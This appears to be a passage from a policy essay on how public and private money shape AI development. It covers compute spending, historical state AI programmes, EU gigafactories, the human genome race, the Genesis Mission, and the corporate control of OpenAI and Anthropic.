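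Private spending has since overtaken the project's $244 billion budget. The four companies plan to spend about three times as much in 2026, although their plans include buildings and foreign sites. The number of chips has probably caught up as well. Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute worldwide. If that total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have passed 27 million within about five months, and the US total would have done so a few months later.

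Nobody has combined the compute that AI companies own. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Berg and Ho calculate that merging American resources would, without extra money, give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. The US government could therefore now speed up development more by combining what companies have already bought and removing obstacles to building power plants than by matching the companies' spending.

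Even a combined project would need time to test its methods on smaller runs before risking a very large one, however many chips it had. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They estimate compute rather than capability, so a project that finished a training run two years early would not necessarily reach AGI two years early.

### Whether public research money adds to private effort

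Public money speeds up a field only if companies don't respond by spending less. Economists call it crowding in when companies spend more of their own money and crowding out when they cut back. The effect is hard to measure because governments often support industries that were already about to grow.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used military budgets to isolate the effect of public money on private research. Governments raise defence research mainly because of wars and threats, which have little to do with a particular industry's commercial prospects. The study used predicted changes in defence research to compare industries across the rich countries of the OECD, as well as individual French firms. On average, 10% more government-funded research led to 5–6% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. An earlier version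 of the estimate was 4.3%, according to the think tank ITIF (2019). The extra private research also raised productivity. Companies in the same industry in other countries increased their research too, which may be a drawback for a government hoping to win a race.

This is good evidence that public research usually adds to private effort, but the percentages don't transfer to frontier AI, because the industries in the study started with a much larger public share of funding. Applied to AI, the estimate implies that raising American federal AI awards by 10%, or about $0.6 billion, would draw in $14–17 billion of private money, which is hard to believe.

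The effect of public money also depends on supply. Extra public money can draw in private research if universities can train more scientists. When chipmakers are already selling everything they can make, a ministry that buys 10,000 chips may be taking them from a company that would have used them. Public spending therefore seems more likely to crowd out private spending on compute than on basic research or training scientists.

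Historical studies have found effects that last much longer than the spending. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which gave research contracts to American companies and universities during the Second World War. In areas and technologies where the office paid for a larger share of wartime patents, inventors went on patenting more until at least the 1970s, and high-technology businesses and jobs followed. The office worked on urgent problems such as radar, and these clusters of inventors and businesses grew up as a by-product.

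The space race produced less impressive results. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) used declassified American intelligence on the Soviet space programme to identify places whose inventors already worked on similar technologies, then followed those places as NASA's money arrived. Manufacturing output, employment and investment all rose in space-related industries. But the gains were about as large as those from other government spending, so the study gives little support to the idea that moonshots speed up the economy more than other spending does.

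How an agency asks for research can matter as much as how much it pays. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) examines a US Air Force programme for small firms that ran two kinds of competition at the same time. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified what it wanted, and in open ones firms proposed their own ideas. The paper compares winners with applicants that had similar scores but missed out. Winning an open award led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, but it made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

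These firms were small and the awards were modest, so the result is weak evidence about a laboratory with a budget of billions. Still, it suggests that a ministry that writes detailed specifications for AI could spend a lot without speeding up development.

### The state-funded AI race of the 1980s

Governments have raced each other in AI once before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, understand speech and converse. The project brought together researchers from the big electronics companies at a new institute in Tokyo. They planned to connect large numbers of processors that would work through chains of logical deductions in parallel, using specially made hardware and software.

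The institute built working prototypes with hundreds of processors, and its researchers advanced parallel logic programming. But hardly anyone wanted the machines. Ordinary computers became cheaper and faster so quickly that specialized ones offered little advantage, and hand-written logical rules captured common sense and language poorly. The ministry spent more than $400 million, and in 1992 it offered the software free to anyone.

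The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993. Its supporters used the Japanese project to persuade Congress to fund it. *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme (Roland and Shiman, 2002), puts the extra spending at about $1 billion. DARPA promised each armed service a different demonstration: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA intended these projects to drive improvements in chips, software and vision systems.

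The parts were not working together on time. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but not handle open country, and DARPA cancelled it before the end of the decade. New managers cut AI research in the late 1980s and moved the programme towards high-performance computing, where it had more success. Some of the work proved valuable much later. Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vans, which DARPA helped fund, were among the first to steer with a neural network, the technique behind today's AI.

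These programmes are evidence that a threat can lead governments to spend public money without knowing where to spend it. Japan's project did not endanger the United States, and neither country had the data or computing power to do what it promised. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, started from the discovery of nuclear fission and a fairly good idea of how to use it.

Private investors were just as enthusiastic about rule-based AI in the 1980s as governments were, and many of the companies they funded collapsed by the end of the decade. This weakens the evidence that governments choose worse than companies do. The two differed mostly in how they stopped. Investors left once customers did, while Japan's government-funded institute carried on with its ten-year plan.

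### China's state funds

Chinese government guidance funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies over more than two decades, up to 2023. Amazon alone plans to spend more than that in 2026. Since 2023, Beijing has created larger national funds. The third phase of its semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and an AI industry fund from January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, often over several years, rather than the amount the funds have spent.

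Some evidence suggests that government investment in AI companies draws in private money. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that government funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did, but that these companies then grew faster. Private funds often invested after a government fund had. Their decision to follow is more persuasive than the faster growth, because companies that start from a low base can grow quickly without being good investments.

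It is harder to assess how much compute this money has delivered. Pilz and colleagues found that China had about 15% of the performance in their supercomputer dataset in early 2025 and the United States about 75%, but these shares include private machines. Some of the public capacity may also be of little use. In *MIT Technology Review*, Chen (2025) relayed Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments had built data centres in places with cheap power and few customers, often without the technical knowledge to run them.

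American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a larger fund may not lead to more of the best chips. Some of China's most successful work has also been privately funded. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its first models. State funding has very probably increased the number of Chinese AI companies and data centres, but the published fund figures cannot show how much working compute it has added or how much sooner China's leading models arrived because of it.

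### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's programme is much easier to judge. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan for AI gigafactories, very large data centres that governments and companies would pay for together. Slides from EuroHPC, the EU body in charge of the tender, show that it first planned to open the tender in the last quarter of 2025. EuroHPC later said it would open in "February 2026 or later". The tender opened on 30 July 2026.

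CDE Almería, a Spanish centre for information on the EU, sets out the terms, and Agence Europe gives the number of processors involved. Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, a smaller kind of public computing centre, has 25,000 processors.

| | Medium-sized sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project in phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
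| Further EU money in phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Processors in phase one | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Processors in phase two | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |

The seven projects together could receive €5 billion from the EU, which the participating countries have to match. The Commission hopes this will attract at least €20 billion of private money. But only €1 billion of the EU's share, the amount for phase one, is currently available, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The rest depends on the budget starting in 2028, which EU politicians have yet to agree on. Eighteen countries have promised about €3 billion in total and nine have promised nothing, according to a Politico report relayed in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government,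 for one, said its budget had no room.

The gigafactories had delivered no compute by late November 2026, and nobody had started to build one under the programme. EuroHPC plans to pay for computing time only after it has accepted a working machine, so it has probably paid the future operators nothing so far. By early November, it had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the February date to countries needing time to complete their budget procedures. In the same notice, EuroHPC told bidders who had already started or submitted a bid to enter it again.

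If EuroHPC signs the gigafactory contracts in 2027, the operators will have up to 18 months to open the first phase. By then, more than three years may have passed since the announcement. xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in just over four months, according to Berg and Ho, though that excludes the time spent raising money. If every gigafactory completes its second phase, together they will have at least 600,000 processors. If each processor matched an H100, that would be about 3.5% of the world's AI compute in Stanford HAI's count, but the world total has been more than tripling every year.

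Bidders have also become sceptical, which adds to the problem of slow budgets. The Commission had expected four or five expressions of interest in AI gigafactories and initially received 77, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But according to a news site's report relayed by Fakti.bg, industry experts say very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules also call for an even split between training and running models, while the experts estimate that demand is about 30% for training and 70% for use.

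If the experts are right, the delay may have saved Europe from buying chips it could not use, and the chips it eventually buys should be better value. If computing power per euro grows by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, it would be about 1.7 times as high after two years. That would benefit taxpayers, but it would not reassure a government that believes it is in a race.

Private companies can build without waiting for EU funding. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech bidder, is already building its data centre near Prague and will open it even if it loses the EU competition for public money, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* (2026). If it wins, part of the subsidy will replace money the company would have spent anyway, unless it uses the subsidy to build a larger data centre or finish sooner.

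## How public and private money affect what is built

A subsidy that replaces money a company would have spent anyway doesn't change what the company builds. Public money makes more difference when it pays for something private investors would not have funded.

Private investors favour results that a company can sell and keep from its rivals, such as a coding assistant whose underlying model stays on the company's own servers. A free database of protein measurements might do more good, but its funder would have little to sell. A public agency can fund the database, but it answers to ministers, legislators and voters, who may prefer cancer research, jobs in a particular region or weapons.

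There are many exceptions. Google DeepMind gave away the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. It had trained AlphaFold on structures that scientists measured largely with public money. Governments also keep some of the research they fund secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

### Why rivals choose the quick project

In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) give two reasons why firms choose the wrong research. Firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

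An example with invented numbers shows how racing distorts the choice. A firm can work on either of two projects:

- The quick project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it takes two years on average, and is worth 10.
- The slow project succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it takes five years on average, and is worth 15.

The first success ends the contest, and firms discount future income at a rate of 0.1 a year. A firm's expected payoff is then

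payoff = its own rate × value ÷ (sum of all firms' rates + 0.1)

The sum of the rates accounts for the chance that a rival finishes first, and the 0.1 for the cost of waiting. A firm with no rivals chooses the slow project, because 0.2 × 15 ÷ 0.3 is 10, while 0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.6 is only about 8.3. With one rival, its payoffs are as follows:

| The firm's choice | If the rival chooses slow | If the rival chooses quick |
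|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.0 | 3.75 |
| Quick | 6.25 | 4.5 |

The quick project is now better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both choose it and expect 4.5 each. They would have expected 6.0 if both had chosen the slow one. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the RAND model of two countries, except that the firms give up a more valuable invention instead of safety.

Competition, not private ownership itself, causes the problem here, because a single owner of both laboratories, whether a government or a company, would put both on the slow project. Impatience can have the same effect, since even a firm with no rivals would choose the quick project if its discount rate were above 0.25. Patience only partly solves the problem, because even if both firms' discount rates were below 0.05, each would choose the slow project only if it expected the other to, and would otherwise choose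 the quick one.

A bigger reward for success wouldn't help either, because doubling the value of both projects doubles every payoff in the table and leaves the choice the same. Bryan and Lemus use similar reasoning to argue that patents and prizes may fail to steer research well even when they produce the right amount of it. A funder could instead reward only the slow project. Raising its value from 15 to a little over 18 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did. But the funder would have to know which project to reward, which means judging inventions before anyone has made them.

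*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) uses a more detailed model to study which projects drug developers chose in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments began to subsidise vaccines heavily. Vaccines were harder to develop than treatments but more valuable to society. A good treatment also reduces the value of a later vaccine, but the treatment's developer doesn't bear that loss. An earlier draft, *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (2020), shows that after the disease spread around the world in March 2020, new treatment projects multiplied while vaccine projects started at the same rate as before.

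Bryan and colleagues estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had assigned firms to projects for the good of society. Only 10.2% of that gap remains when the model lets firms earn the full social value of what they invent, so racing seems to explain a fairly small part of the missing vaccine work. The larger problem was that companies could not collect most of the benefit of a vaccine, a problem that public money can solve. These figures are estimates from a model, since nobody can observe which projects a planner would have assigned.

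In the same paper, Bryan and colleagues warn governments that want to set up a laboratory that a new competitor makes racing worse, whether or not it seeks a profit. A large non-profit that works on the valuable long-term project may therefore push companies towards quicker ones. Bryan and colleagues prefer targeted research subsidies, promises to buy the more valuable invention, and permission for firms to do research together.

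The effect in AI is probably weaker than in the two-firm example, because several companies sell similar models and no company's success has ended the contest. It could still matter for a laboratory that knew a slower way to build more reliable AI. Its investors would have to believe that customers would switch to its system after years of building their businesses around less reliable ones.

### The race to sequence the human genome

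In the late 1990s, a public project and a private company competed to sequence the human genome. Because they covered many of the same genes under different rules, economists can compare the research and product development that followed for each gene. The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that the company's restrictions reduced both by 20–30%.

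The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter founded Celera, which intended to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project then moved its target to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Many observers credited Celera with the change. Both sides published drafts in February 2001, and Celera stopped sequencing. The public project declared the work complete in April 2003.

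Competition therefore changed the product as well as the date. Under pressure from Celera, the public laboratories put a quick, incomplete sequence ahead of the near-perfect one they had been aiming for. This looks like the choice in the two-firm example, but the outcome was better because the public project still finished the slower version. It had a reason to continue after Celera's draft because its funders wanted the data to be free and had never planned to sell it.

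The two sides had very different rules about access, which Williams describes in detail.

| | Human Genome Project | Celera, 2001–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of data | Online within 24 hours of sequencing | Mostly with the 2001 draft, though a few subscribers had earlier access |
| Academic research | Free | Free if non-commercial; institutions could buy database access for $7,500–15,000 per laboratory a year |
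| Drug companies | Free | $5–15 million a year |
| Commercial products | No permission needed | A licence negotiated with Celera |
| Passing the data on | Allowed | Forbidden |

The 24-hour rule came from an agreement among the heads of the largest laboratories at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, and did not follow automatically from public funding. It replaced an American policy that had given scientists six months. A laboratory that broke the rule could expect the violation to count against its future grant applications.

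Drug companies paid Celera even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it". Private money added urgency in this case. Celera found customers who cared about getting the genes two years sooner, and it had a reason to hurry that the public project had lacked.

Celera's restrictions applied to 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, until the public project sequenced them again. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

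These simple comparisons are unfair to Celera because some public laboratories deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. Williams dealt with this partly by following each gene over time and partly by comparing Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year of its release.

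Research on each group of genes increased in the year the genes became free to use. The yearly number of papers on the two groups then became similar, but for years scientists still knew less about the genes freed in 2003. The data are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

Companies could buy a licence from Celera, but the restrictions still did a lot of damage, perhaps partly because of timing. Companies usually negotiated only after they had found something useful. By then they had already spent their research money, which left them in a weak position to bargain. A company that foresaw this might have chosen to work on a different gene.

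Williams cautions that her results do not show that Celera's entry did more harm than good. If Celera brought the finished genome forward by even a year, researchers gained that year on nearly all genes, while the restrictions affected 6% of genes for two years at most. Williams suggests that a one-off payment might have been better than the restrictions, for example if the government had bought Celera's data and released it. That would have kept the speed of a private competitor without limiting access.

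Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, reached a different result for gene patents. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents made no important difference to later research and investment on those genes. They also found that patented genes had been more valuable than others before anyone patented them, the opposite of the bias in Celera's genes.

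The two findings are compatible because patents and database contracts restrict different things. An inventor has to publish the details to get a patent, while Celera's customers had to promise not to share its data. But Celera also let academics read the data for free, so secrecy can't fully explain the difference. The findings suggest that the terms of access matter more than whether a private company owns the result.

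Closed AI models are more like Celera's genome database than like patents. Companies sell access to them under contracts, and outside researchers cannot examine or modify the weights. Open-weight models partly make up for this, as the public genome did, and have recently trailed the best closed models by months. But Celera's customers knew roughly when the free version would arrive, whereas nobody has promised that open-weight models will keep following this closely.

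### The Genesis Mission

The largest American attempt to direct AI with public money is the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) lists its six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. President Trump's order also called for a shared platform of government data, supercomputers and specialised AI models.

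In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that smaller awards were $500,000 to $750,000 and larger ones were $6 million to $15 million over three years. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 of them, fewer than 6%, in July after reviewing their merits.

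Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies are more involved than these figures suggest, because 157 take part, compared with 142 universities. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear facilities more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

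A second announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), added 12 larger awards worth $159 million in October. One will pay to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size, so that scientists can train AI models on it to design hardier crops and useful microbes. Investors would be unlikely to pay for this if everyone could use the result. Another pays for a detailed computer simulation of a fusion device belonging to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which leads the project. Private investors might have funded this simulation, since the company stands to gain most of the benefit.

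An executive order of September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", which appears in the title, and the National Science Foundation now applies it to the AI research it funds. The term does not refer here to the kind of superintelligence Bostrom described. The awards are for AI tools that help with particular scientific problems, and do not amount to a state project to build AGI.

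Companies also supply much of the AI that the researchers use. Engadget's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* reports that the Department of Energy offers award winners advanced models and software from its industry partners, and that Microsoft contributes cloud computing and AI credits. The government chooses the scientific problems, but companies largely decide what the general-purpose models can do. If a model is bad at chemistry because few customers need that skill, the government can pay for a specialised one, but it has much less influence over the next general model.

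The $5 billion that press reports often give as the Genesis Mission's budget consists of commitments from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). These commitments include research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities. They cover much more than the funding for the 278 projects, which MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* connects to the $293 million call. The White House announcement does not separate new money from existing budgets, so the $5 billion is a poor measure of how much extra research will take place.

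Some of the money may come at the expense of other science. In Riddle's NPR report *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, the Yale biologist Farren Isaacs says he was trying to renew a federal grant when he learned in January that the whole programme was ending. He then applied to the Genesis Mission and won funding. His laboratory already used AI to design genomes, so he did not have to change direction much. A biologist whose work had no use for AI would have had to change subject or look for money elsewhere.

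The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that the Genesis research was worthwhile but left out large areas, including much of the social sciences. He noted that a White House report on its science plans mentions AI more than 100 times but never mentions climate. Public funding can support work that has no market, but election results also affect which work it supports.

### Cuts to basic research

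While expanding the Genesis Mission, the White House has proposed cutting funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in most sciences. The White House requested $4.0 billion for 2027, down from about $8.8 billion in each of the two previous years, according to Liu. The proposed $4.8 billion cut is about sixteen times the Department of Energy's $293 million funding call.

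Only part of the cut would fall on AI. NSF says on *Super Intelligence*, a page about its AI work, that it invests more than $700 million a year in AI. But its other research matters to AI too. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that future advances might come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers. He supported the Genesis Mission as an addition to NSF's work but not a replacement.

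Congress sets the budget and may not approve the requested cut. It rejected a similar one for 2026. Still, the White House's senior science adviser said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

If Congress did agree, public money would shift from open-ended research towards projects with a practical goal and a deadline. Bryan and Lemus's work suggests this would be a mistake, because companies already have plenty of reasons to do the quick, practical work. The case for the Genesis Mission is that better tools could make all scientists more productive, but the scientists who use those tools would still need funding.

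### What military buyers ask for

Armed forces need AI with features that few other customers want. It may have to run on classified networks, keep working when an enemy jams communications, or fit inside a small drone. DARPA's battle-management project of the 1980s was an early attempt to meet such needs.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy covers some of the same things. Its seven leading projects include AI agents that help commanders plan and manage battles, new ways of fighting with and against AI, better simulations, and faster ways to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons that exploit it. But the projects also include AI models and agents for the department's ordinary office work, much like the products companies sell to banks.

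The Pentagon starts with commercial models for many of these tasks. In mid-2025 it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million, if spent in one year, would be about 0.1% of the capital spending that the four largest technology companies plan for 2026. Such contracts can pay for adapting a model to military work, but they are too small to determine how a company designs its main product.

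The Pentagon may have more influence through its conditions than through its money. In its AI strategy, it told officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for separate military testing. It also told them to require contracts that allow any lawful use, which contributed to its dispute with Anthropic. A company that accepts such terms may have to remove restrictions it would have kept for civilian customers.

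The expected buyer of a technology can affect what gets built as much as whoever funds its development. Some private investors fund weapons. Anduril, an American defence company, has raised billions of dollars from them to develop autonomous aircraft and other systems that it hopes to sell to governments. Military funding, in turn, does not always produce weapons. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, also contributes to the Genesis Mission, whose defence goals include the early detection of biological threats, according to Engadget. Few private customers would pay for a national warning system, although everyone would benefit from it.

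### Research on safety

Safety research has some of the features that made vaccines unattractive to drug companies. If a laboratory finds and publishes a way to stop AI systems from deceiving their users, every competitor can use it and the whole world benefits, but the laboratory collects only a small part of that value. Companies have stronger reasons to fund safety work that customers notice, such as preventing a model from deleting their files.

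There are no reliable figures for comparing the share of AI research money that companies spend on safety with the share that governments spend. Companies do not publish comparable accounts, and much of the work has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Public money could pay for the safety research that companies neglect. But a government that sees AI mainly as a contest with a rival country may neglect it too. AI safety is not among the Genesis Mission's six priority fields.

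## Who controls a privately funded developer

Many of the people who fund a private developer have little say in how it spends their money. Founders, directors, investors, lenders, suppliers and staff each have some power over the developer, and if it needs more money, it usually has to give some of them more power.

### The holders of control

Founders are hardest to remove when their shares carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares in Meta carry ten votes each, which gives him about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. Shareholders who think Meta spends too much on data centres can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote him. Alphabet has shares with one vote, ten votes and none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, although neither has run the company since 2019.

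xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and paid in its own shares. xAI's investors therefore own part of a much larger business that Musk also controls. In June, SpaceX was about to list its shares at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, according to Christopher, in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated social purpose against profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024.

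Investors often accept founder control. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not be the reason, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

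A board can dismiss the chief executive and reject a budget, but it gets most of its information from the executives it supervises. A founder with a majority of the votes can usually replace the board. Investors in unlisted companies negotiate vetoes or pay in instalments that depend on conditions. Lenders have little say until the borrower misses a payment or breaks another term of the loan, when they may be able to dictate new terms.

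A developer's compute suppliers are often also its shareholders and lenders. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to finance some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. These suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry an ordinary claim on profits but no general vote.

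Suppliers have more power through their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that a supplier may have these rights without having used them. But Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, but it has to keep growing to pay these bills, regardless of who holds the votes.

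Staff have no formal control unless they own voting shares. But they can threaten to leave for a rival with enough computing power for them to resume their work quickly. This threat decided the best-known struggle over control of an AI company, at OpenAI in 2023.

### How OpenAI's need for money changed its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no owners. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, an arrangement similar to a windfall clause written into the shares.

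Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion in total. It had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder, but could not appoint the directors.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

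The board kept its legal powers throughout, but using them would have left it in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Altman's removal and return also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first planned to separate the company from the non-profit completely, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states.

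Investors were also pressing OpenAI to restructure. The Japanese investor SoftBank made a $22.5 billion payment conditional on its doing so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

| | Non-profit, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
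| What investors could earn | Nothing, since they were donors | Up to a cap | No limit |
| Microsoft's position | None | Reportedly about 49% of profits, and exclusive cloud rights | About 27% of the shares, access to technology until 2032, no exclusive cloud rights |
| The non-profit's position | Ran everything | Controlled the company and would receive profits above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors |

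Microsoft held a stake worth around $135 billion, and its access includes any AGI models that an independent panel has verified, according to Fortune (2025). The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone.

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met several conditions:

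- Only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarises the Delaware terms.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests, under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release.
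- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before restricting the Foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can go to court if a dispute arises, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

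Formally, these powers are strong. The rule on safety decisions is particularly useful, because a public benefit corporation would otherwise have to balance safety against profit. But the fourth condition allows most directors to sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors may be supervising themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the company.

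Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that he lost in 2026 because he had sued too late, and that his lawyer planned to appeal. The loss does not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises to donors, but it removed a serious threat to the company's leadership shortly before OpenAI applied to list its shares.

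OpenAI has continued to sell shares since the restructuring. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any of the new shares, that sale alone cut the Foundation's stake from about 26% to about 22% and Microsoft's from about 27% to about 23%. The Foundation's right to choose directors does not depend on its stake, so these sales reduce its financial interest in OpenAI but not its formal control.

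### Anthropic's trust

To avoid relying on a board that answered to investors, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors through a special share that carries no claim on profits. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a different special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, judging by the holdings Lichtenberg reports, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The special share lets them give those shares away without losing control. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions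 as the public's. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to choose directors who were willing to do so. The trust also lost its majority on the board when one of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026. The seat was still empty in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

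People have long disputed who can change the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under rules that Anthropic had not published. By September 2026, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, but loops suspected that the unpublished trust agreement gave them one.

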